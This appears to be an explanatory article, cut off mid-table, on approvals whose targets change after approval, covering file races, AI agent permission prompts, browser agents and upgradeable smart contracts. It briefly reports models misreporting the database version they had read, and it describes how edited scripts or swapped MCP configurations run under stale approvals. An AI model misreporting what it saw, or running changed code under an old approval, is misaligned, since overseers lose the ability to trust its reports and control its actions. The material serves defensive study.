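# Approving an action whose target can change its behavior after approval

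## What does an approval cover when its target can change?

Computer systems often require approval before an action that could do harm. A person or another program reviews the proposed action and decides whether to allow it, and the system records the decision. Many such actions name something to call or run, such as a script, a package of other people's code, a program on a blockchain, or a service on a distant machine. The name usually stays the same when the code behind it changes, so an approval given on Monday may allow code that nobody has reviewed to run on Tuesday. This problem occurs in cryptocurrency wallets, tools that assemble software, and AI assistants that ask before they act.

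Suppose a developer asks an AI assistant to publish a new version of a company's website. The assistant requests permission to run `sh ./deploy.sh`, which uses the program `sh` to carry out the commands in the text file `deploy.sh`. The developer opens the file, finds twelve lines that copy the site to the company's server, and clicks yes. The assistant's software stores the wording of the command. Before the command runs, the file is edited, perhaps because a colleague's changes arrived through the shared project folder or the assistant rewrote the script while fixing something else. It now has a thirteenth line that deletes a customer database. The software finds that the command still matches the stored wording and starts `sh`, which reads the edited file and carries out all thirteen lines.

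Until March 2026, OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents, let a caller obtain approval for a command such as `sh ./script.sh`, rewrite the script, and run the new text under the old approval, according to GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026). The maintainers' first fix, on 7 March, covered shell scripts and a few other kinds. A day later they found that it missed scripts run by `bun` and `deno`, which execute JavaScript, and shipped a fuller fix on 9 March. OpenClaw now takes a snapshot of such a script when the user approves it and will not run the script if it has changed since.

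### The parts of an approval

The *target* of an approved action is the contract, file, package or service that the action calls or runs, in this case the file `deploy.sh`. The action contains only a *reference* to its target, such as a name, an address, a path, a tag or a URL. Here the reference is the path `./deploy.sh`, which means roughly "whatever file has this name in the current folder". The *overseer* is the person or program that decides whether the action may go ahead. The overseer in the example is the developer, but it can also be software. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user.

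The *approval record* is what the system stores about the decision and compares with the action before running it. Its *binding* is the part that fixes what may run, and if anything in the binding changes, the approval ends. The developer thought the approval covered twelve lines of text, but the binding included only the two words of the command.

A system can tie an approval to the text itself by storing a *digest*, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character digest whatever the file's size, and changing one letter of the file produces a different digest. If the assistant's software had stored the digest of `deploy.sh` beside the command and recomputed it before the run, the two values would have differed, and the thirteen-line version would have gone back to the developer.

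The assistant is an *AI agent*. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software, which gives the model tools for taking actions at its own discretion. In a *tool call*, the model outputs a tool's name and inputs, and the scaffolding carries out the request. Some tools are local, such as one that runs shell commands. Others belong to outside parties, and agents find and call many of these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Under its specification, a model may discover and call tools automatically, but a human should always be able to deny a call.

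A target has plenty of time to change while an agent works. Lilienthal and Hong point out in *Mind the Gap* (2025) that an agent plans a series of actions and mixes its tool calls with reasoning in ordinary language, so time passes between checking a fact and acting on it. Older software could often combine the check and the action into one indivisible step, but agents have no established way to do this.

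### Where the change can fall

In the `deploy.sh` case, the developer gave a *one-time approval*, which covers a single run, and the script changed before that run started. The wait between approval and run can be a fraction of a second or several days.

A *standing approval* covers future actions until somebody withdraws it, so the target can also change between uses. When Claude Code wants to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the user can answer "Yes" or choose to allow `npm test *` without being asked again. The second option saves a rule that applies in future sessions anywhere in the same repository (the project's files and their history). Anthropic offers this option only where the prompt can show every command the rule would allow. The rule matches the text of the command, but what `npm test` does depends on a configuration file in the project, and the rule still matches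 after somebody edits that file.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, treated tool configurations similarly. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) describes how, after a user accepted a harmless MCP configuration in a shared repository, anyone able to edit the file could replace its command without triggering a warning or a new approval request. The company fixed the flaw in version 1.3.

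Token allowances are standing approvals as well. Under the ERC-20 standard of Ethereum, a public blockchain, a token holder can call a function named `approve` to let the spender at a given address withdraw tokens repeatedly, up to a set amount. If the spender is a program and its code changes, the allowance stays the same.

A change can also occur in something the target calls. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, describes a reviewer who approves `deploy.yml`, a file that does little except start Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from descriptions in other files. After the approval, somebody edits one of those other files, giving the deployed system permission to write to a storage area. The digest of `deploy.yml` still matches because nobody edited that file.

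Such edits are common. In the history of 20 public repositories, Hossen counted 542 saved changes to files that an approved run would read. Checking only the approved file would miss 296 of them (54.6%), because they left that file unchanged. One repository supplied 130 of the 296. Without it, the share missed drops to 43.6%, so the figure depends heavily on which repositories are sampled. A run's *authority set*, all the repository files it is configured to read, is often hard to determine.

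A protection against one kind of change may not protect against another. Checking a digest of `deploy.sh` detects an edit to that file whenever it is made, but not an edit to a second script that `deploy.sh` calls. Under a standing approval for the whole deployment, an edit to either script can change what runs until the approval ends.

An approval record can be wrong from the start, and watching the target for changes would not fix that. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines seventeen published and fixed flaws in three agent products. In twelve of them, the approval had never covered what the agent went on to do. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed, such as a rewritten script or a tightened policy. Thirteen of the seventeen flaws come from a single product, so the ratio is a poor guide to how often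 each failure happens elsewhere.

### A formal condition, and what it leaves out

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the failure in *Atomicity for Agents*, a study of agents that operate a web browser. In one example, an agent looks at the Forbes homepage and decides to click on a certain spot. An advertisement loads over that spot while the agent is still thinking, and the click lands on the advertisement.

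Write `s_c` for the state of the world when the agent checks and `s_u` for the state when the action takes effect. Write `Bind(a, s)` for the thing that action `a` refers to in state `s`. The failure occurs when

`s_c ≠ s_u` and `Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)`.

The action, "click here", stays the same, but what it refers to has changed, which can happen only if the two states differ. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents against three kinds of change, using nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. Every agent failed on at least one kind.

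Applying the condition to `deploy.sh` requires deciding what counts as "the thing". If `Bind` returns the file at a given path, the result is the same before and after the edit, so the condition is met. If it returns the file's text, the results differ and the approval fails. The developer would plainly want the second reading, but the formula allows either, and OpenClaw's original design amounted to the first.

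Even a careful choice of `Bind` does not protect against every change. Some of the browser agents identified a button by its identity in the page's underlying structure instead of its position on the screen. These agents often resisted the overlaid advertisement but failed other tests. In one, the instruction was to buy a ticket only if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. Jiang and colleagues describe the problem with the "buy" button in this way: "the target remains the same while its meaning or validity changes".

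Three kinds of target raise the difficulty in different degrees:

- A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain at a fixed address, where other people's transactions can call it. Some contracts are *proxies*: the proxy keeps the address and the data, and runs code held in a second contract, the *implementation*, which whoever controls upgrades can replace. After an upgrade the address is the same, and so is the proxy's own code.
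- A *dependency* is a package of code that a project uses and did not write. The project lists it by name, often with a range of acceptable versions, and an installer fetches a version that fits. The same line in the list can bring in different code next week. Those bytes do reach the user's machine, though, and a program there can compute their digest.
- A *remote service* runs on its operator's machines. The caller sends a request and gets a reply, and ordinarily never sees the code. The operator can rewrite all of it behind the same URL and the same tool name.

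With a proxy or a remote service, `Bind` can return the same contract or service at both check and use while the action does something different, so the condition must also cover behavior. If `Do(a, s)` stands for what action `a` does when it runs in state `s`, an approval fails when either `Bind` or `Do` differs between check and use in a way that mattered to the overseer's decision. That qualification is vague, but it seems hard to remove. A weather service gives a new forecast every hour and a currency exchange quotes a new price every second, and nobody would want either change to cancel an approval.

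Behavior is also hard to check, because no program can decide, for every possible pair of programs, whether the two behave alike. A practical system therefore ties the approval to something it can compare quickly, such as a text, a digest or a version number, and uses that as a stand-in for behavior. But the stand-in and the behavior don't always change together. Rewording a comment in `deploy.sh` changes the digest without affecting the run, while upgrading a proxy can change everything the contract does without changing the digest of the proxy's code.

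Santos-Grueiro deals with this by limiting "binding" to what the request itself states, such as the target and the inputs. Facts outside the request, such as a file's contents and where a path leads, are "premises", and the service that carries out the action must check them again at the moment the action takes effect. The current implementation behind a proxy would presumably be a premise too. An "Allow Always" rule can still count as valid permission under this scheme, provided the approving service derives a separate permission from it for each exact action, within a recorded scope that covers the action's full input. The practical weakness is that somebody has to list the premises that matter, and a service will not check a fact that its policy leaves out.

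### Complete mediation

The classic rule for this kind of check is *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." It is one of eight design principles for protecting stored information that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They added that designers should be skeptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an authority check, and that if authority changes, the system must update any remembered results.

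An approval record is a remembered authority check, so the warning applies to it. Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking mainly of changes in who may do what, as when an owner withdraws a user's access to a file that the user still has open. Santos-Grueiro describes a present-day version, in which an agent prepares a deployment, the approver revokes permission, and the deployment goes through anyway because the files are unchanged and the service checks only the files. With `deploy.sh`, the file changed while the permission stayed the same, so a system that tracked every revocation would still have run the thirteenth line. If an approved target can change, the system has to update its record of the approval when the target changes, as well as when permissions do.

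Checking every time is also not enough, because complete mediation specifies when a check must happen but not what it should compare. The assistant's software checked the command immediately before running it, but compared it with a record that contained only the command.

A stricter reading would replace standing approvals by asking the overseer to approve every action. But Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and another of the eight counts against applying this one so strictly: protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. A developer who sees the same prompt for the fortieth time in a day is unlikely to open the script again. Approving every run would also still leave a gap between approval and execution, which is when `deploy.sh` changed.

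## Why can a check made before an action be out of date when the action runs?

Programs usually check something in one step and use it in another, and other programs keep running in between. The best-studied case comes from Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux and macOS. A Unix program can run with its owner's privileges, often the administrator's, no matter who starts it. Several versions of `xterm`, which opens a window for typing commands, ran this way and could save a record of the session to a file the user named. Because `xterm` could write to any file on the machine, it first had to check whether the user had permission to write to that one.

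On Unix, a program can call `access` to check whether a user has permission to use a file, then call `open` to open it. Each call takes a path, and the system looks up that path separately each time. If somebody replaces the file at that path between the two calls, the program checks one file and opens another, which might be the machine's password file.

Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, define the general flaw: a program checks that an object has some characteristic, then takes an action that assumes the object still has it when it does not. The flaw is exploitable when the program leaves an interval between the check and the action, and someone untrusted can change the object, or what its name refers to, during that interval. If only the administrator can alter the file and the folders that lead to it, the interval is harmless. Bishop and Dilger's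 tool for finding such intervals in source code reported 24 possible ones in the mail program `sendmail`. A person still had to work out which of them mattered, since that depends on who can change what on each machine.

The `deploy.sh` example meets both conditions, since a colleague or the assistant could edit the script between the click and the run.

### Repeating the check

One response is to recheck repeatedly after opening the file. Dean and Hu (2004) proved in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* that no number of rechecks can guarantee safety under certain conditions. Their theorem covers programs that can check permission only through the path, on systems where no single call both checks permission and returns a handle that stays tied to the file. It also assumes an attacker who can win every race. Such an attacker puts a permitted file at the path just before each check and puts the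 forbidden file back just after it. Every check passes and every other call finds the same forbidden file, so the program has no inconsistency to detect.

They then dropped the assumption that the attacker always wins. In their scheme the program checks and opens the file once, then repeats the pair `k` more times, confirming each time that it has opened the same file as before. That makes `k + 1` checks alternating with `k + 1` openings, or `2k + 2` calls with `2k + 1` gaps between them. Each check has to find the permitted file and each opening has to find the forbidden one, so the attacker must win a race in every gap. If the chance of winning each race is `p`, and the races are independent, the chance of winning them all is

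`p^(2k+1)`.

To estimate `p`, Dean and Hu attacked the plain check-then-open sequence on several machines. They succeeded once in 1.5 million attempts on a single-processor Linux machine and 14 times in a million on a similar machine running FreeBSD. They succeeded 117,573 times in a million on a machine with two processors, where the attacking program could run at the same time as its victim. They put `p` for realistic programs between one in a million and one in ten, and suggested `k = 7`, which requires an attacker to win 15 times in a row.

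| Chance of winning one race | Chance of winning all 15 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^-15 |
| 0.5 | 0.00003 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 |

At `p = 0.1`, an attacker making a million attempts a day would wait nearly three million years, on average, for the first success. At `p = 0.99`, the attacker succeeds on six out of seven attempts, and the program would need more than 1,700 extra rounds to bring the chance of success back down to 10^-15.

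The following year Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a reply also titled *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, showed that an attacker could make winning each race nearly certain. They also defeated a stronger, randomized version of the defense, and concluded that privileged Unix programs must never use `access`. Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues report in *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* that Hu agreed Borisov's group had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the scheme. Hu added that the theory was still valid but relied on the attacker having a real chance of losing.

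Multiplying 15 copies of `p` is right only if the races are independent. Dean and Hu called that assumption "obviously not realistic", but argued that some dependence would not hurt the analysis because the attacker's chance would still be a product of 15 probabilities. That is true if each factor is the chance of winning a race given that the attacker has won all the earlier ones, but those later chances can be far higher than the first. Suppose an attacker synchronizes with the program on one attempt in ten, wins every race on those attempts, and loses every race on the others. The measured chance of winning a single race would be `p = 0.1`, but the chance of winning all 15 would also be 0.1, and adding more rounds would not lower it.

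Dean and Hu had named this kind of synchronization as the greatest threat to their scheme and seen it in their own experiments. To get enough successes to count, they made the victim program pause after each call. When the pauses varied randomly in length, attacks on the Linux machine succeeded 99,992 times in 100,000 with no extra rounds, 43,479 times with one, and 550 times with five. When the pauses were all the same length, the attacker could stay synchronized with the program, and nearly every attack succeeded even with a fairly large number of rounds.

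Tsafrir and colleagues published a repaired version in 2008. Cai, Gui and Johnson (2009) defeated that too, and advised programmers to use methods that have been proven secure.

### Opening the file once

The lasting fix removes the second lookup. When a program opens a file, Unix gives it a *file descriptor*, a number that refers to the file itself rather than its path. Programmers call this kind of reference a *handle*. If somebody later puts another file at the path, the descriptor still refers to the first one. Bishop and Dilger compare a path to a chain of pointers, any of which another program might redirect, and a descriptor to a single direct pointer. So the program should open the file once, then use that descriptor both to check the file and to read or write it.

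A program can look up the permissions of a file it has already opened, but Tsafrir and colleagues point out that those permissions do not determine whether the user may access it. If everyone can read the file `y` but it sits in a private folder `x`, other users still have no right to read `x/y`. The program can avoid this problem by giving up its extra privileges before it calls `open`. The system then checks the user's own permissions along the whole path and opens the file in a single operation, returning a descriptor only if the permissions are sufficient. Dean and Hu knew of this method, but they wanted something more portable because the calls for giving up privileges behave differently across versions of Unix.

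A handle fixes which file the program uses, but the file's contents can still change. Bishop and Dilger list two ways an object can change: its name can come to refer to something else, or the object itself can be altered. If an assistant kept `deploy.sh` open from the moment of approval, it would be safe if somebody put another file at that path. It would still run the thirteenth line if a colleague had added it to the same file. To prevent that, the assistant would need a stored digest to check the file against, or a saved copy of the approved text to run instead.

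### Longer gaps in AI agents

The gap between the check and the action lasts seconds for an AI agent, while in a file race it typically lasts milliseconds. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed an agent that operates a desktop computer and found that it acted an average of 6.51 seconds after capturing the screen.

Lilienthal and Hong introduced TOCTOU-Bench, a set of test tasks for agents that call tools, in *Mind the Gap* in August 2025. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test set in which agents handle simulated bank accounts, messages, travel bookings and office files. They kept the 66 tasks that needed at least two tool calls and did not involve planted instructions. They then reviewed the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand, and marked the task as vulnerable if an early call read something, such as a calendar, and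 a later call relied on its being unchanged. They found 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable. This count measures how common the pattern is in ordinary office work, but not how often something would change between the two calls.

They tried three defenses:

- *Rewriting the request.* A model reworded the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
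- *Monitoring.* Software watched for risky pairs of tool calls, using a list that GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, had drawn up from the tools' descriptions. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences among the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14% among the plans that the agent itself produced.
- *Fusing tools.* The software combined risky pairs into single tools, so that the second call followed the first without the model thinking in between.

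With all three in place, the average gap between the paired calls fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%.

The fall in vulnerable runs is hard to interpret. Before the rewriting, 55 of the 66 plans (83%) were vulnerable, so the 12% must refer to something narrower, perhaps only the runs that the monitor flagged. If it covers all 66 tasks, the fall from 12% to 8% is only about three runs. The software shortened the gap considerably, but it could fuse only the pairs on the monitor's list, and the monitor missed most of the vulnerable sequences. A newer model might produce a better list, but Lilienthal and Hong attribute the problem more to missing information than to the model, because the monitor had only the tool descriptions, without the user's request or the agent's plan.

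Fusing two calls removes the agent's chance to make a decision between them, a drawback that these figures don't measure. For example, an agent might read a calendar and then decide whether to send an invitation. If the calls are fused, somebody has to write the condition for sending it into the tool itself.

### Checking a web page just before the click

In a study published in March 2026, Jiang and colleagues tested their ten browser agents on a benchmark named DynWeb. It has nine purpose-built pages, on which something changes on a fixed schedule after the agent has looked. Each page comes with one plain instruction, such as "open advertisement A", and an exact test of whether the agent did the right thing. The benchmark also includes five real sites that change by themselves, such as eBay and Amazon, which rotate the promotions on their front pages. An agent that failed one case of a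 given type of change failed every case of that type.

| What changed on the page | Cases | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, as when a pop-up covers the link | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Data, as when a price rises past the user's limit | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry, as when a login code runs out | 2 | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that handled layout changes are the ones that select a button by its identity, much as a program uses a file descriptor to refer to an open file. If the button is gone, the click usually fails instead of landing on something else. One of the seven that click by position, Midscene, also reads the page's structure, but it still failed every layout case. Selecting by identity didn't help against data changes, just as a file descriptor doesn't prevent someone from editing the file.

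Some of these failures would do little harm. In one case, the agent has to report Apple's share price from Yahoo Finance, where the figure updates every few seconds, and a slightly old price counts as a failure. Jiang and colleagues scored only whether the action still matched the page, not the resulting damage. The ten-out-of-ten result shows that none of these agents rechecks the data it relies on, but it is much weaker evidence of how often their users would lose money.

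Just before the agent acts, a defense called *pre-execution validation* checks whether the page has changed. While the agent plans, two monitors built into the browser record changes to the page's structure and text and to the sizes of its elements. If they have recorded no changes, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

Jiang and colleagues tested this validation on one agent, a sample application from OpenAI. They ran each of the 14 cases ten times and counted a case as a failure if any run went wrong. Without validation, the agent failed every case, and a warning in its instructions to watch for page updates made no measurable difference. It failed none when validation was added. Validation added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, while the model's reasoning typically takes 5 to 15 seconds.

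But the page changed in all 14 cases, so software that canceled every action would also have scored perfectly. Many ordinary pages change constantly as advertisements refresh. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can cause needless interruptions but do not measure how often. A last-moment check also detects only changes in what it monitors. Xu found that comparing images of a desktop screen just before acting missed changes that were not visible.

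A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click. Jiang and colleagues timed page changes for when the agent was likely to be finishing its planning, and the attack succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials with a fixed time and 3 of 1,000 with a random one. They argue that an attacker can't do much better, because planning time varies and can't be seen from outside. That may well be right for these agents, but a similar assumption failed for Dean and Hu, whose random delays were supposed to hide the program's timing from the attacker.

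### Checking inside the action

Dean and Hu noted that their proof extends beyond files to any system that offers no way to check a thing and take hold of it in one step. Browsers have this limitation because a page keeps running its own scripts, and an outside program has no standard way to pause it during a click. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers accept an action together with a condition, and carry out the action only if the condition still holds.

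Databases can already test a condition and make a change as one operation. For example, a program can tell a database to mark a file as deleted only if nothing refers to it. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared several checks on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, using sixteen kinds of operation that an agent might carry out, such as restarting a job or granting somebody a role. They forced a change between the check and the write. With a separate check just before the write, 45.5% of trials ended in unsafe writes, the same as with no check, while there were none when the check was part of the write.

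When changes arrived at random moments instead, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe with the separate check. Its safety therefore depended on who chose the timing, and a test with random changes would not have revealed the problem.

Zheng and colleagues found a trade-off in what a check inside the write should compare. One method gives each database record a version number and refuses the write if the number has changed. It stopped every unsafe write in the main test but also blocked 80% of the harmless changes, such as an update to an audit field. The other method tests conditions listed as relevant, such as whether a snapshot of the data is still valid. It blocked none of the harmless changes. But when they tried five hazards outside the listed conditions, including a role granted after the approval for it had expired, the second method let through all five. The version check caught three,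 including the expired approval, because those three changed the same record.

The version number also has to come from the software's own record of what the model read, because some models misreported the version they had seen. When the software relied on the model's figure, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when it used its own record.

### Why a shorter gap does not help a standing approval

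These defenses concern the interval between a check and the action that follows it. If changes happen at random times, the chance of one occurring in a short interval is roughly proportional to the interval's length, so shortening it from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds reduces the risk by a factor of about 22. An attacker who chooses when to make the change can succeed more often than chance would predict, but the change must still occur within the interval.

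A standing approval can become out of date through a change made at any time after it was given, not just in the moments before a run. Suppose a developer tells an assistant in March that it may always run `npm test`, and the assistant still does so in September. About once a month, at random times, colleagues edit the configuration file that decides what the command does. If the gap between a check and a run is 1.77 seconds, the chance that an edit lands in it is about 7 in 10 million. Shortening the gap to 0.08 seconds reduces that chance to about 3 in 100 million. But the chance of at least one edit during the six months is over 99%. Checking the command against the saved rule just before each run would not catch any of these edits, because the command itself stays the same.

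Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, traces both problems to one root cause: "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". The survey groups the races studied by Lilienthal and Hong and by Jiang and colleagues with permissions that outlast their task and tools that an agent checks only when it first finds them. Rashidi is right that the common cause is easy to miss, since researchers on tool protocols and researchers on races rarely cite each other. The remedies still differ, because moving the check closer to the action, or inside it, deals only with a change that happens between the check and the action. A change made weeks earlier is already in place when the last check begins, and the check can detect it only by comparing the target with a record of what the overseer approved.

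## How can a smart contract at the same address run different code later?

Nobody can edit a smart contract's code once it is on Ethereum. This is one reason people trust these programs with money, but it also prevents developers from repairing bugs in place. To fix mistakes or add features, they instead leave the code at the address alone and change something it depends on. Users keep calling the same address, often without noticing the change.

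### A call through a proxy

Suppose Maya uses a *router*, a contract that exchanges one token for another, at an address we can call R. The contract at R is a proxy, and its implementation is at another address, V1. An exchange of 100 tokens goes like this:

1. Maya signs a transaction addressed to R, requesting the function `swap` with the amount 100.
2. The proxy has no function named `swap`, so its *fallback* code runs, as it does for any request that matches none of the proxy's own functions. The fallback code reads the address V1 from the proxy's storage.
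3. The fallback code uses an instruction named `DELEGATECALL` to run the code at V1. That code reads and writes R's storage, not V1's, and it can spend whatever R holds. If it calls a token contract, the call comes from R.
4. The result returns to Maya through R.

In an ordinary call between contracts, the second contract's code runs on its own data under its own address. `DELEGATECALL` runs that code on the calling contract's data under the calling contract's address, so all the router's records and money stay at R.

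To upgrade the router, its administrator puts new code at a third address, V2, and then sends R a transaction that replaces V1 with V2 in R's storage. The next call to R runs the code at V2.

Maya's transaction contains R but not V1. If she signs it while the router is still using V1 and the administrator's upgrade reaches the blockchain first, V2 will carry out her exchange. V2 can also use any permission that Maya gave R months earlier.

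### Where the implementation address is kept

A contract's storage is a very long row of numbered slots, and compilers assign ordinary variables to the low numbers. If a proxy kept its implementation address in slot 0, the implementation might overwrite it, because both use the same storage. Ethereum's *ERC-1967* standard (also known as EIP-1967) avoids this by computing the slot number from the digest of a fixed label, which gives a number so large that no compiler will assign it to a variable.

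Every proxy that follows the standard uses the same slot, so anybody can look up the current implementation. A second slot can hold the administrator's address. The standard recommends, but doesn't require, that a proxy publish an `Upgraded` event whenever the implementation changes.

A related standard, *ERC-1822* (Barros and Gallagher, 2019), proposed the Universal Upgradeable Proxy Standard (UUPS), which puts the upgrade function in the implementation instead of the proxy. Each version then contains the rules for replacing it. Whoever writes V2 can change who is allowed to install V3, and if V2 leaves out the upgrade function, the router may be stuck with V2 permanently.

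ERC-1822 also specified its own storage slot, but newer UUPS contracts generally use the ERC-1967 slot. OpenZeppelin's *UUPS Proxy*, documentation from a company whose contract code many projects reuse, combines UUPS with an ERC-1967 proxy. A contract can follow both designs because ERC-1967 specifies where the implementation address is stored, while UUPS determines where the upgrade function is.

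Some projects run hundreds of proxies with the same code. They can use a *beacon*, a contract that stores one implementation address for all of them. Each proxy looks up this address in the beacon whenever somebody calls the proxy, so changing the address upgrades every proxy at once. The upgrade doesn't change the proxies' own code or storage, so a wallet that compared a proxy's code and storage slots with those it had recorded at approval would find no difference.

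A contract can also depend on replaceable code without `DELEGATECALL`. A lending contract might call a separate contract for prices and store that contract's address in a variable. Whoever can change the variable can change how the lending contract values a loan, even if the lending contract's own code is permanent.

### Destroying a contract and building another in its place

Until 2024, a developer could destroy a contract and later put different code at the same address. The `SELFDESTRUCT` instruction erased the contract's code and data. The developer could then get the same address again because Ethereum computes a new contract's address from the creator's address and either a counter or a value the creator chooses. Programmers call this a *metamorphic contract*. The drawback of upgrading this way, according to *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications*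 (2024), is that the old contract's data disappears with its code.

An attacker used this method in May 2023 to take over the governance of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of cryptocurrency. Holders of its token, TORN, could lock their tokens to vote on changes. Each proposal was a smart contract. As Composable Security's *Understanding the Tornado Cash governance attack* explains, the proposer had to publish the contract's source code and submit its address. If the vote passed, anyone could have the governance contract run the code at that address with `DELEGATECALL`, which let that code change the governance contract's own records.

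The attacker's proposal would supposedly penalize relayers, the operators who pass on users' withdrawals, for cheating. According to Rekt's *Tornado Cash Governance*, its code was said to use the same logic as an earlier proposal, but had an extra function that let the attacker destroy the contract. After the proposal passed, the attacker destroyed the contract and put new code at the same address. When the governance contract ran that code, the attacker received 1.2 million votes, more than the roughly 700,000 legitimate ones.

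Voters could have found the extra function by reading the published code closely, but the proposal's supposed resemblance to an earlier one gave them a reason not to look. Even a voter who had studied every line would not have read the code that ran, because the vote approved an address and that code was not there yet. Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* called the result "effectively a bait and switch".

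OpenZeppelin (2023) estimated the loss at about $750,000, with $275 million at risk, while Fortune (2023) reported that the attacker had taken more than $1 million. The attacker then proposed to undo most of the changes, and token holders approved that proposal on 26 May.

Ethereum blocked this method in March 2024 with EIP-6780. `SELFDESTRUCT` now erases a contract only if it runs in the same transaction that created the contract, as *On-Chain Analysis of Smart Contract Dependency Risks on Ethereum* (2025) describes. Otherwise, it transfers out the contract's ether and leaves the code and data intact. The Tornado Cash attacker could not have cleared the approved address under this rule, because the proposal's contract was created before the vote.

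The change did not affect proxies, because upgrading a proxy doesn't erase any code. Someone who reads a contract's code on Ethereum can now rely on that code staying there, but still has to check whether the contract runs code from another address.

### What changed for ordinary accounts

Most people hold cryptocurrency in an ordinary account, which they control with a secret number called a *private key*. These accounts used to have no code, so a payment to one only increased its balance. Since May 2025, owners have been able to attach a contract's code to their accounts.

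*EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) lets the owner of an account choose a contract whose code the account will run. The owner signs a short authorization containing the contract's address, and the network writes a pointer to that address into the account. Any later call to the account runs the contract's code on the account's own data and money. The pointer stays until the owner replaces or clears it, although an early draft would have removed it at the end of each transaction. The authorization is therefore a standing approval over everything in the account.

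The owner signs the contract's address, not its code. Buterin and colleagues considered including the code in the signed message, but rejected this because computers on the network would have needed to look up the code just to work out who had signed. An owner can also make an authorization valid on every compatible blockchain, and the same address may hold different code on another blockchain. If the chosen contract gets its instructions from something its operator controls, such as a beacon, the operator can change what the account does without a new signature.

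The designers expected wallet software to deal with this danger. They wrote that websites should not be able to ask a user for such a signature, because few users can judge the code they would be letting into their account.

Most of the early use was malicious. *Who Swept My ETH?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the first ten months on Ethereum's main network and found 6.68 million valid authorizations, called delegations, from over 1.85 million accounts. About 70% pointed to *sweepers*, contracts that immediately forward any incoming ether, Ethereum's own currency, to an attacker. More than 600,000 accounts did not promptly remove or replace a malicious delegation.

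Attackers did not necessarily deceive the owner in each of the 4.67 million malicious delegations, because an attacker who has already stolen a private key can sign the authorization without the owner. Li and colleagues found only 20,443 transactions in which a sweeper took ether, or roughly one for every 228 malicious delegations. Many of the affected accounts may have been empty or abandoned. Li and colleagues traced one attacker's address that had collected a little over $2,800 from 194 such transactions.

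Somebody can lose money even if the sweeper's own code never changes. For example, an employer might pay a worker at the same address every month for two years. In the third year, the worker's account, which the employer had known only as a plain destination, starts pointing to a sweeper. The employer checks that the address is the usual one and approves the payment, and the sweeper sends the money to a stranger.

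### How often contracts change

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of Upgrades*, assembled the largest record of contract upgrades. They searched the transaction histories of Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain, a similar blockchain, for contracts that had used `DELEGATECALL` to run code from more than one address. They then analyzed the code of these contracts and kept the contracts that read the second address from storage, where somebody could change it. Finally, they checked the history of that storage to see whether the address had changed.

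One study identified 830,387 upgradeable contracts, of which 83,085 (10%) had been upgraded at least once. Other studies found much lower rates. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) traced 32,186 proxies on Ethereum and found that developers had upgraded 583 of them (1.8%). *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson, 2024) classified 3% of 44 million contracts as upgradeable and found that only 0.34% of those upgradeable contracts had been upgraded.

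The studies counted different things. Wang and colleagues excluded any contract that had run only one other contract's code, which removes most of the proxies that have never changed and raises the upgrade rate. Qasse and colleagues relied on announcements such as the `Upgraded` event, so they would have missed unannounced upgrades.

Contracts that people use probably change more often than these rates suggest. Qasse and colleagues report that about 90% of contracts had only one transaction, usually the one that created them. Developers have little reason to upgrade a contract that nobody calls.

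Only 24,955 of the upgraded contracts in Wang and colleagues' data, or 30%, kept the implementation address in a slot specified by ERC-1967 or ERC-1822. This makes the standards look less popular than they are, because many upgraded contracts are copies of one another, such as wallets that a company creates for each customer, and share the same sequence of implementations. There were 20,902 distinct sequences, and by their breakdown about 88% belonged to contracts that follow the standards. The 30% figure is still the relevant one for the owner of one of these copies, because software that checks only the standard slots will not find the code that the copy runs. Block explorers, the websites where people look up contracts, missed most of the upgraded contracts.

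### Hostile upgrades and honest mistakes

Wang and colleagues also collected 37 security incidents involving upgradeable contracts from four public databases. The incidents date from July 2017 to October 2024, so they don't include the Bybit theft of February 2025, when thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange by replacing the code behind its wallet.

| What went wrong | Incidents | Example |
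|---|---|---|
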